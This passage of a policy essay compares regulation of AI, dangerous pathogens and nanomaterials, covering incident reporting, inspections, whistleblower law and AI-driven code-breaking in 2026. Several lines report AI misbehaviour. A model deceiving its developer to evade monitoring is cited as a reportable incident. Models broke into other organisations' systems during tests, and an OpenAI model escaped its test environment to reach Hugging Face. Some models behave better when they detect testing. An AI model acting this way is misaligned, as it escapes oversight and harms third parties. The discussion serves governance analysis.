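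Signing the code is voluntary. Google and OpenAI signed but Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the AI Act itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. New York could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation.

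The reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, which is very narrow in the state laws. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Most other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The one important exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report that even if nobody is hurt.

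In 2026 several AI companies voluntarily disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Most of these incidents would probably not have met the state definitions, though some might have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing them, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar incidents other companies did not disclose.

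### What the other laboratories must disclose

American rules on dangerous pathogens are stricter than any of the AI laws. The federal government lists roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. With a few exceptions, such as very small amounts of some toxins, a laboratory must register before possessing anything on the list. Fewer than 250 organisations have registered. Everyone with access needs an FBI security check, the laboratory must keep an inventory, and inspectors can arrive unannounced.

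A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a listed agent and file a full account within seven days, even if nobody is hurt. An organisation that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of more than $500,000, and knowingly possessing a listed agent without registering can be a crime. However, a laboratory that creates a dangerous new virus may not have to register, because the rules apply mainly to listed agents.

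Disclosure between countries is much weaker. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their highest-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. In recent years only about half the members have submitted one. Some members keep their declarations from the public, and no international inspector checks whether they are accurate.

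The EPA's 2017 rule on nanomaterials required companies to report once on certain materials they had made or processed in the previous three years. They had until August 2018 to report what each material was, how much they produced, how they made it, and how much of it workers were exposed to, along with any existing health data. They did not have to run new tests. A company that wants to make a new nanoscale form of a chemical must normally report 135 days before it starts.

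The reports are not annual, so the EPA could learn that a company made 200 kilograms of a material in 2017 but never learn, under this rule, that it now makes 20 tonnes. The French register requires a new declaration every year from anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams. The American rule also exempts most companies with annual sales below $11 million, as well as small quantities used only for research and development. A laboratory inventing a new nanomaterial is therefore exempt at the stage Baum wanted regulators to watch.

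The EPA had tried a voluntary scheme first, in 2008. About 30 companies and trade groups described more than 120 materials, but the agency estimated that around nine-tenths of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing. This suggests that AI companies may not keep disclosing incidents out of goodwill, although there are far fewer of them than nanomaterial companies and their silence would be easier to notice.

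### How to inspect a factory without learning its secrets

Any transparency standard has to protect trade secrets, or companies will fight it. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors have dealt with this problem since 1997, and their methods are the best model for a common standard.

Suppose a factory uses thiodiglycol, a chemical found in some inks that can also be turned into mustard gas in a single step. The inspectors need to know whether the factory is helping anyone to make mustard gas, but they do not need the recipe for the ink. The treaty allows "managed access", under which the factory and its government can limit what the inspectors see. They may:

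- remove sensitive papers and log off computers
- cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty
- restrict chemical analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty
- let the inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of entering all of them.

If the factory keeps something covered, its government must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the covered object has nothing to do with weapons. The treaty sets out these measures mainly for "challenge inspections", which one country can demand of another. As of 2025 no country had demanded one, but inspectors use similar protections on routine visits.

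The inspectors' equipment can protect secrets too. The instrument that analyses samples has a "blinded" mode, in which software compares the results with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. The inspector learns whether the ink contains a mustard gas ingredient, but not what else is in it.

The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar compromise for AI audits. A developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The main difference is that chemical weapons inspectors work for an international organisation, whereas an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The law forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other and does not allow the fee to depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

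The blinded instrument is harder to copy in AI and biology. An AI inspector could run an agreed set of tests on a model and see only the scores, without handling the weights. But nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a general-purpose model might do, whereas chemists can list the ingredients of mustard gas. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave better than usual. In a biology laboratory, a genetic test could reveal whether a listed pathogen was in a freezer without identifying the other samples. But a positive result might only mean the laboratory was developing a vaccine, and a negative result would not rule out work on the pathogen next month.

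### Why nuclear accounting does not transfer

Nuclear inspectors rely much more on counting. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, and its inspectors check that none has gone missing:

missing material = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − measured final stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg should have 80 kg left. If inspectors measure 79.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. The method works because removing plutonium reduces the remaining stock by the same amount.

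If a thief copies AI weights, the formula gives zero because the company still has the set it started with. The formula is nearly as unreliable for living organisms. A thief could take a drop too small for anyone to miss, and bacteria that double every 20 minutes would grow from a single cell to about a billion in ten hours (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion). Counting vials can reveal a careless loss but not a theft this small.

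Nanomaterials cannot copy themselves, so a regulator could in principle account for them by weight, though weight is a poor guide to their danger. For spherical particles of density ρ and diameter d, the surface area per gram is 6/(ρd), so a gram of particles with a tenth of the diameter has ten times as much surface to react with the lungs. Two factories could each report a tonne of the same substance and pose very different risks because their particles differ in size.

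Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in AI because they can't be copied the way software can. A register of chips would show who could train a frontier model, but not what the model could do or whether someone had stolen it.

Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The objection about secrets was the weaker one, since chemical inspectors had already shown that secrets could be protected. Cheating is hard to detect because a tank that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a good cleaning removes much of the evidence. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons therefore work quite differently. Nuclear inspectors measure quantities, chemical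 inspectors look for particular substances and check what factories do with them, and the biological treaty has no inspectors.

### What a common standard could contain

Registration would be the easiest part to share. Wilson also wanted to start by registering laboratories, though only those above a danger threshold. Any regulator needs to know who runs a laboratory, where it is, who owns it and whom to call in an emergency. The New York State Senate already requires most of this from large AI developers. It also makes privately held companies name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and divides the cost of oversight among the developers. Little in these rules is specific to AI, so the same form would work for a virus laboratory or a nanotube factory.

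The threshold for registering would have to differ, however. A $500 million revenue test would exempt nearly every university that works with dangerous pathogens. New York exempts academic AI research at its accredited universities, which is sensible as long as they cannot afford to train frontier models, but a similar exemption for pathogen research would leave out many of the laboratories that matter most. Even within AI, the right threshold will change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

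Laboratories in different fields could report incidents on the same form and to the same office. The European Commission asks AI developers for the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the response, and a biologist could give the same information after a leak. A 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life would also be reasonable in any field. A common rule should probably follow the pathogen rules and include releases or escapes that hurt nobody, since these can alert regulators to a problem before it causes harm.

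Slow harms need a different reporting trigger, because lung damage that builds up over fifteen years has no single incident date to report. American chemicals law already requires a company to tell the EPA promptly when it obtains evidence of a substantial risk from a chemical, including a nanomaterial, even if there has been no accident. The same duty would suit an AI company whose tests revealed a dangerous ability.

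Different fields could also share some confidentiality rules. One law could settle who may see unredacted documents, how long laboratories must keep the originals and what happens to an official who leaks them. But what to publish would still depend on the field. Illinois will publish a list of its registered AI developers, whereas federal law exempts the names and locations of registered pathogen laboratories from freedom of information requests, since such a list would help a thief.

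Inspectors would still have to measure different things in each field: computing power and behaviour for an AI model, the strain and its containment for a pathogen, and particle size, surface and exposure for a nanomaterial. A university that worked in all three fields could register once, with a technical annex for each, and report any accident to the same office, but it would need three different inspectors.

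## Would one whistleblowing law protect every researcher?

Laboratory staff see what happens there every day, while inspectors visit only occasionally. Baum wanted a single whistleblowing policy because a researcher who fears a colleague's project is in much the same position in any field. Wilson went further and wanted scientists to have a duty to report colleagues who broke the rules. Legal protection for researchers who speak up currently depends on the technology, the country and sometimes the job title.

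### What the law has to settle

Legislators writing a whistleblowing law have to answer five questions:

- Whom does it protect? Most laws protect employees, and some add contractors, former staff and job applicants.
- Which concerns count? Some laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others include serious dangers. The worker usually needs a reasonable belief and does not have to be right.
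- Who may receive the report? It could be a manager, a regulator, a legislator or, as a last resort, the public.
- What can the worker get after retaliation, and who has to prove why the employer acted?
- Can an employer use a secrecy agreement to take these rights away?

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which helped him more than the law did. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

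They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. This is especially common with emerging technologies, because legislators have seldom had time to ban what is dangerous. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

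Evidence can also be dangerous to disclose. An accountant can prove fraud by handing over the accounts, but a biologist who wants to prove that a virus is dangerous may have to reveal how to make it. Going to the press, the traditional last resort when officials do nothing, could then cause the harm the biologist was trying to prevent.

### Many statutes or one directive

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead put protections into separate statutes, often after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron, for example, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Four of the statutes show how much the terms vary:

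| Statute | Reports it protects | Time to complain | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | Dangers to workers | 30 days | The Labor Department can sue for the worker's job and back pay, but the worker cannot |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | Risks from chemicals | 30 days | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Fraud at companies with publicly traded shares | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay and costs |
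| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Breaches of securities law, reported to the financial regulator | Usually 6 years | Reinstatement and double back pay |

A chemist who spends five weeks looking for a lawyer will have missed the deadline to file a complaint under the chemicals statute, while an accountant at the same company would still have months or years to file one.

Congress is still filling gaps in whistleblower protection one at a time. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would help some workers at defence companies but nobody at a private biology laboratory.

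The EU also began with rules for particular sectors. It adopted a common law because of concern that the existing rules were fragmented between countries and limited to certain sectors, according to EESC (2026), an evaluation by the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions. That law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. It covers reports about ten areas, including product safety, the environment, public health and nuclear safety, as well as EU finances and the internal market.

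The directive is generous on most of the five questions. It protects contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but workers can go straight to the authorities. Workers can also go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. No contract can remove these rights. Workers may even disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to reveal the breach, but the directive doesn't change the rules on classified information.

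It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

The directive covers only reports of a "breach" of certain EU laws, which limits its use for new technologies. A breach includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of those laws, so the directive helps a researcher whose company has found a loophole in a rule, but not one whose field has no rule.

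### New protections for AI workers

AI has attracted more whistleblowing proposals than any other emerging technology. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has protected some staff of frontier AI developers since January 2026, even when the danger they report breaks no law. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send each whistleblower a monthly update, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

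But this protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. Contractors have neither protection, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

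The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident). An engineer who expected 40 deaths would not qualify for protection, nor would one who expected hundreds of deaths spread across small incidents. The institute points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. It doubts that the state's maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation would deter a large developer, though a worker can also sue for damages.

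The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the U.S. Senate, is broader. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or an employer's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Workers who won their cases would get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive workers' rights under the act.

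The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Labor Department under a procedure borrowed from an aviation law, which has a 90-day deadline for complaints. If that deadline applies, workers who miss it won't be able to sue, even if most of the six years remain.

The bill has supporters in both parties but has not become law. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill's future as also uncertain by mid-November. A third version appeared in the draft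 Great American AI Act, which its authors later split into separate bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In the EU, the AI Office runs a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that whistleblowers can stay anonymous, write in any EU language, and answer questions through a secure inbox. When the channel opened, the law did not automatically protect them from retaliation, so they relied mainly on confidentiality. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's whistleblower directive would cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026.

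According to AIWI, which publishes a guide to the channel, the AI Office can assess a concern whether or not it involves a violation, but the directive protects only people with reasonable grounds to believe that their report falls within its scope. Someone could therefore report a lawful danger through the channel and have no protection afterwards. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel too, but probably could not rely on a European country's employment law to keep an American job.

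### Three researchers

Consider three invented researchers, each worried about a project that breaks no law.

An engineer at a large AI company thinks its next model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company has followed its published safety framework and said nothing false. A biologist at a private laboratory has a colleague who is making a virus more transmissible. The laboratory takes no federal money, and the virus is not on the government's list of dangerous pathogens. A chemist at a nanomaterials firm notices that a new fibre is shaped roughly like asbestos. The firm has no test results to report, and nobody has ordered it to run any.

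Each of them tells the responsible authority and loses their job a week later. Courts have not settled most of these questions, so the table gives their likely legal position.

| | AI engineer | Biologist | Nanomaterials chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California now** | Protected only if the job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected for reporting the danger to workers, but probably not the danger to the public | Probably protected by the chemicals or workplace statute |
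| **California with the federal AI bill** | Protected if the company failed to respond properly to the danger | Protected only if the danger comes from AI | No change |
| **New York now** | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| **EU now** | Probably protected if the model is on sale, but doubtful before then | Doubtful | Probably protected |

The chemist is fairly well protected because chemicals law is old and broad. The American statute protects workers who help to carry out its purposes, and the EPA can order tests, so a report about an untested fibre plausibly qualifies. In Europe, the directive's list includes the main chemicals law, and the chemist could argue that selling an untested fibre of this shape defeats that law's purpose.

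In Europe, the engineer's legal protection depends on when they give the warning. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that does this badly may be breaching it. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The biologist may have seen the most dangerous of the three projects but has the weakest protection. The US government's 2026 policy on risky biology does not bind a laboratory without federal funding, and the pathogen rules do not cover an unlisted virus. The EU directive would help only if the biologist could connect the danger to one of the laws it lists. It does not generally cover rules on workers' health and safety, such as those that protect laboratory workers from infection, and only tells the Commission to consider adding them.

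Under the federal AI bill, the biologist's protection could also depend, strangely, on how the colleague designed the virus. A report about it might qualify as a report about the use of AI if the colleague had used an AI tool, but not if the colleague had designed the same virus by hand.

New York avoids this problem with one general law. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to a single person. It doesn't list specific technologies, so it covers fields that do not exist yet. This is good evidence for Baum, at least on which concerns should count.

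The wording could still leave the chemist unprotected. Federal law has long used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to protect government employees, and judges applying it consider how likely the harm is, how serious it would be and how soon it could happen. A fibre that scars the lungs after fifteen years might fail on the last point if New York's judges reasoned the same way. A general law for emerging technologies should therefore specify that delayed harm counts.

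### Do the protections work?

Most evidence on whistleblowing comes from financial fraud, and little comes from emerging technologies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. That figure probably overstates the average risk, because it leaves out people who reported quietly and kept their jobs.

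Legal protection did not help many of these people. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, workers won only 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Many lost because they had missed a deadline or because the statute did not cover their employer, so nobody decided whether the employer had retaliated. Some of the other claims were surely weak. But losses over deadlines and coverage are to be expected when protection depends on fitting the right statute, and a general law would prevent some of them.

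Larger awards make up for poor odds only to a point. Suppose an engineer on $300,000 a year is out of work for two years while suing, and so loses $600,000 in pay. Double back pay would be worth $1.2 million, but with a 10% chance of winning, the claim is worth $120,000 on average. Double back pay covers the loss on average only if the worker has at least a 50% chance of winning, so the rules on the burden of proof matter at least as much as the size of the award.

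Rewards seem to encourage reporting. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can claim a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed only 14% in industries where such claims were not available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

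But rewards are hard to extend to the three researchers. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A lawful project produces no penalty, so a researcher who reported one would receive nothing. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, but officials would have to judge how useful it was, perhaps years before anyone knew. The federal AI bill offers no rewards.

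The European evidence is mostly about whether countries have adopted the rules properly. All 27 member states now have whistleblower laws, but none fully complies with the directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The European Commission's 2024 review found weaknesses in which reports the national laws cover and how they protect people from retaliation, according to JD Supra's summary. Governments paid fines for adopting their laws late, but by April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the laws' content.

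The Commission was supposed to publish a fuller evaluation by 17 December 2025. It was still collecting answers to a questionnaire the following April, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). Meanwhile, the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, based on visits to five countries, found clearer laws and better reporting channels but major gaps in practice. Many of the people the EESC consulted thought the directive covered too little. None of this shows whether European whistleblowers suffer less retaliation than before 2019.

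### One law or one office

A government could write one law that protects researchers in every field, or open one office that receives their reports and passes them to specialists. The EU has a common law, but each country chooses which authorities receive the reports. The United States has separate laws, but the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 of them.

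The American half does little for the engineer or the biologist, because an office cannot protect someone no statute covers. The office could offer confidentiality, as the EU's AI Office did at first, but employers can often guess who made a report, especially when only a few people knew about the project.

Under a general law without a competent office, a report may also reach someone who cannot judge it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's Attorney General and emergency services office both need specialised expertise to assess reports about AI. Reports about a virus or a fibre would each require different experts. An intake officer would have to protect the researcher's identity, store the evidence safely and find the right specialist quickly, but would not need to understand any of these subjects in depth. A report about a virus designed with AI might need two specialists.

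The EU directive already contains a simple version of this. An authority that receives a report outside its powers must securely forward it to the right authority and tell the person who reported. A researcher who picks the wrong authority therefore loses some time but is still protected.

The US Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures from employees across most federal agencies. If it finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is right, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back. The agency's experts do the technical work, and the Office checks whether their findings seem reasonable. A similar office for private laboratories could send disclosures to the relevant regulator, which would usually be more independent than an agency investigating itself.

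A single intake office would hold sensitive material, including virus designs and the names of people in every field who had reported their employers. One leak could discourage researchers in all those fields from reporting. The office could reduce the damage by keeping each field's files on separate systems and letting specialists see the evidence without the whistleblower's name.

The general law should come before the other reform, because researchers need to know that they are safe before they contact anyone. Congress could keep the sector statutes, including any stronger protections, and add a minimum standard that covers any substantial danger to the public, with a single deadline of perhaps two years.

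Even then, the biologist's warning might achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Most officials who heard about the virus would be in the same position. A whistleblowing law can protect the biologist's job, but somebody also needs the power to stop the experiment.

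## What falls between separate regimes

The fictional biologist who lost a job over a dangerous virus had found a gap between the rules on listed pathogens and those on federally funded research. Baum's argument from coverage dealt mainly with fields that have no regime at all. Convergence raises a different worry. Even if every ingredient of a product or experiment has its own regime, the regimes may all fail to cover a danger that arises only when somebody combines the ingredients.

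### Why separate rules might fail

In *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation*, Helbing and Ienca (2024) describe sensors and computers spreading into objects and living bodies until the line between physical, digital and biological technology blurs. One of their examples is the digital pill, a medicine combined with a monitoring system that records whether the patient takes it. They give three reasons why rules for a single field cannot cope:

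- Most rules have a narrow remit. The EU's medical devices law covers one domain and its AI Act covers one technology, but a converging product belongs to several of each.
- Official risk categories leave out interaction effects. Laboratories mostly test nanomaterials for harm to living matter, with too few standards for how particles clump together or interact with radiation over many years. Regulators check brain implants for infection and bleeding, but not for changes in the patient's sense of self.
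- Laws stop at borders, while the effects of these technologies do not.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, at least for medical products. The FDA approved a digital pill in 2017, and it has an office that decides which division leads the review of a product that is both a drug and a device.

Merging regulators would not solve the problem of interactions between technologies, although that problem is a better argument for a single regime. The metal wires in some implants can heat up inside an MRI scanner, even though the implant and the scanner are each safe alone. The FDA now expects manufacturers to test for this because somebody noticed the problem. A larger agency would also have to notice such a problem before it could ask for tests. With 50 materials and 20 kinds of exposure, there would be 1,000 pairs to test under either arrangement.

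A single national regime would stop at the same borders as separate national regimes. That limit is a reason for a treaty, which could cover one technology or all of them.

Helbing and Ienca also propose ten principles. Several would extend existing law to new cases. Regulators would define toxicity more broadly and require nanoparticles in the body to break down within a reasonable time. Governments would check converging technologies against the treaties on biological, chemical and certain conventional weapons. Courts would punish hacking a body at least as severely as hacking critical infrastructure, and protect a person's "digital twin", a detailed computer model of them, at least as well as a photograph. Other principles include an ethical framework based on the medical codes of Nuremberg and Helsinki, protection of mental privacy, special attention to vulnerable people, and open public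 decisions.

Only the tenth principle is about who should carry out the others. Helbing and Ienca think that bodies such as the UN and the World Health Organization should have solved most of these problems by now but have not, so they suggest considering a new specialised organisation or consortium. They also say that no single entity can govern converging technologies alone, and they still want national regulators. Their new organisation would therefore be closer to a strong coordinator than to Baum's regime. They praise the breadth of the OECD's working party on biotechnology, nanotechnology and converging technologies, which already existed but had produced no binding international rules.

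Their examples are mostly things that could go wrong, and they acknowledge that many of the uses they describe are still in development. Biology and cryptography are better tests because AI has already changed what people can do in both.

### A virus designed with AI

Researchers were slow to connect AI and synthetic biology. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, reviewed 169 peer-reviewed papers and found that only 81 explicitly discussed AI's impact on synthetic biology. Five dealt with generative AI. A year later, scientists in California used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked.

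Suppose a privately funded American company wants to make a virus that kills tumours. It downloads a small AI model built for biology, trains it further on public data about human viruses, orders the DNA for the best design and builds the virus in its own laboratory. At some point, somebody ought to ask whether the virus could spread between people.

| Step | United States | European Union | What is left out |
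|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model** | State laws on the largest models | AI Act, mainly for general-purpose models | Smaller models built for biology |
| **Training data** | Privacy rules for human data | Privacy rules for human data | Public data on dangerous viruses |
| **DNA order** | Grant conditions and voluntary checks by suppliers | Voluntary checks; the draft Biotech Act would make them compulsory | Private buyers, and orders split between suppliers |
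| **Laboratory** | Rules on listed pathogens, worker safety and federally funded work | Directive on work with modified microbes, which covers private laboratories | In the US, unlisted viruses in private laboratories |

The gap for models comes from the way legislators measure them. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each piece of training data. Evo 2, the DNA-writing model mentioned earlier, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

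6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a 45th of the threshold in the American state laws and less than a quarter of the EU's. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, a threshold Evo 2 would have easily exceeded. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An amended rule could restore the lower threshold without merging the regimes. It still wouldn't catch the company's extra training on human viruses, which takes very little computing, so the rule would have to depend on what the finished model can do.

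Genetic sequence data are harder to control because the main public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, copy one another's new entries every day. A merged American regulator could restrict only one of the three. An agreement among the people who run them would achieve more, so a coordinator is better suited to this task than a merged regulator, although nobody can recall the copies that already exist.

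A DNA supplier can stop a project to build a dangerous virus by refusing to make the DNA. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. Each supplier saw only its own order. American policy has relied on telling federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders, so a company spending its own money can buy from one that doesn't. Closing both gaps takes a law that requires every supplier to screen its orders and lets suppliers compare suspicious ones. The EU's draft act would introduce the screening requirement.

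AI has also made screening less reliable, but in this case informal coordination worked well. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA for them. They had privately warned the software's makers, and after most of them patched it, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The AI specialists and the DNA suppliers did this without a common regulator, though nobody could have compelled a supplier to install the patch.

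An amended rule would also close the gap at the laboratory. The EU already has such a rule in its directive on the contained use of genetically modified microbes, which requires every laboratory to assess the risks and notify the authorities, whoever pays for the work. For the two most dangerous classes of work, the laboratory must wait for consent before starting. Congress could pass something similar without reorganizing any agencies.

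A more serious weakness of separate regimes is that each holds only part of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one customer in 100,000 wants to cause harm. An AI company's monitoring flags 90% of such customers but also 1% of innocent ones, and a DNA supplier's checks are equally good. If one company flags a customer and the other's result is unknown, the chance that the customer is dangerous is about 1 in 1,100, which is too low to justify much of an investigation. If both flag the customer, and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 1 in 13.

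The real gain would be smaller, because an honest virologist would tend to trigger both flags. I still think this is the best version of the argument from convergence. A merged regime would bring the two flags together automatically. A legal channel between AI companies, DNA suppliers and an investigator would do the same with less upheaval. However, privacy and competition law may prevent the companies from building one on their own.

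### Code-breaking in 2026

Cryptography had no equivalent of a laboratory inspector, and for good reason. Cryptographers routinely attack one another's schemes and publish the results, because a scheme earns trust only by surviving many attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, followed this practice. It described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

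Later discoveries were more worrying. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

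By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reportedly asked the companies to pause their AI cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, it wanted them to confine such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. OpenAI had paused, and Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google had practically stopped in November.

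The companies' statement did not mention a pause. The news agency AFP even took the statement to mean that their tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Both accounts could be right if the companies stopped open-ended research but kept testing new models before release.

Much of the response looks improvised. The NSA made a request, apparently without relying on any specific legal power, and the companies apparently stopped in different months. In December, with the research already on hold, the agency was still considering permanent rules. The options Faisal lists are requiring security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive code-breaking, giving the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limiting what commercial users can do.

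Public communication was no better organised. On 29 November, 21 cryptographers launched a group to advise on disclosing broken schemes, with a website but no launch statement. A day later Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. The papers were unrelated to the secret findings, and the one new attack would be slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use. But rumours had already alarmed cryptocurrency investors. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asking why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Two members of Congress were still requesting a classified briefing hours before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

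Opinions differ on how well the government handled it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and AI companies had been talking privately since the summer, and calls the result smart and proactive. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that the field had also prepared for its algorithms to fail. Replacements existed, and a White House memo in June had already told federal agencies to move their most important systems to them by 2030 or 2031, depending on the function. After the discoveries, OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own deadline up to the first half of 2027.

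The plan for repairing broken cryptography was fairly good, but the government had no rule for the discovery itself. It had not settled whom a company must tell, who can order the company to stop and for how long, or who decides when to publish. The state AI laws did not help, because a mathematical discovery that has hurt nobody is not an incident under them.

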